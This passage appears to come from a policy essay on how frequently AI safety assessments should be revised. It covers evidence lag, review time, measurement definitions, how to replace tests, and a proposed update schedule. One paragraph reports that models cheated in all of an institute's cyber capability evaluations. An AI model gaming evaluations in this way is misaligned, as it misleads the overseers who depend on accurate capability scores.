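| Incident report in New York | The incident | Deadline in the RAISE Act | 72 hours |

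The first Safety Report needed an update before it was published, even though only eight weeks passed between the end of writing and publication. In December 2024, during that gap, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done much better than earlier models on tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio had to add a note about the results at the front of the report.

### Publishing more often without rushing the review

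Publishing sooner after the evidence cutoff would help less than publishing more often. Suppose an annual report comes out two months after its writers stop taking evidence. Just before the next edition, its evidence is 14 months old. At the UN panel's doubling rates, the length of tasks that AI can complete has by then grown by a factor of 4 to 11. Eliminating the two-month delay would reduce this only to a factor of 3.3 to 8. If the assessors kept the delay but published every three months, the evidence would be five months old just before the next edition, and the growth would be by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4.

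Assessors can keep up with AI without giving up careful review. The National Academies' 2015 review of the surveys is 143 pages long. Its 12 reviewers had about a month to comment on the draft, and the committee then took nearly two months to revise it. Reviewers could check a five-page update on one capability much faster, and could still take several weeks if the evidence was difficult.

The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score means little until someone has checked how the model achieved it. An assessment that changed its conclusions within days of every announcement would often have to change them back, just as anyone who acted on BICEP2's first result would have had to do.

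The institute was probably right to publish the Zero Energy results with a clear warning rather than delay them until it had fixed the setup error and rerun the test. The two newer models had succeeded in all 23 completed runs, and organizations needed time to improve their defenses. If the models had succeeded in only half of the runs, the head start might have explained their successes, and a delay would have been easier to justify.

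The experts' time is harder to find than the reviewers'. The UN panel averaged nearly five online meetings a week for its preliminary report, and people with other jobs can't keep that up for a three-year term. Paid staff could draft frequent updates from test results, and the experts could check the conclusions and decide what governments most need to know. The Safety Report's secretariat already includes staff from the AI Security Institute, but people outside the institute should review any update that relies on its tests.

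### What should change slowly

Some parts of an assessment, most clearly the definitions of its measurements, work better if they rarely change. AI agents can often solve harder problems if evaluators let them use more computing power, and the AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on computing power changes both a model's measured capability and how fast progress appears to be. If an assessment raised the limit between two editions, readers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the models. An assessment that adds a higher limit should therefore keep the old one for comparison.

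The tests can't stay the same for long. Zero Energy can still show that a weaker model has caught up, but not which of two stronger models is more dangerous. An assessment could keep the same rules for what counts as a success, how many runs a test needs and how to report uncertainty, while replacing the tests when models become too capable for them.

Membership can also change slowly. New members need time to learn the procedures and each other's subjects, and a three-year term is short enough to bring in people with new expertise. If a subject becomes urgent during a term, the organizers can invite a few specialists to help with one update.

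The schedule below is one way to combine these speeds.

| Part of the assessment | How often to revise it |
|---|---|
| Members and rules on conflicts of interest | Every three years |
| Definitions and rules for measurement | Every three years, or sooner if someone finds a serious error |
| Full account of risks and safeguards | Every year |
| Findings about what AI can do | Every three months, and within three weeks of a major surprise |
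| Facts about serious incidents | Within days, with the analysis to follow later |

"Major surprise" also needs a definition, or the members will argue about it each time. One option is to ask them every three months which tests they expect models to pass before the next update, and to publish early if a model passes a test that most of them expected no model to pass for another year. By de Zoete's account, Zero Energy would have met that condition.

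When a test needs replacing, evaluators should run several recent models on both it and its replacement before retiring it. Otherwise the record of progress restarts with every new test, and at the current pace an assessment might need a new test every few months.
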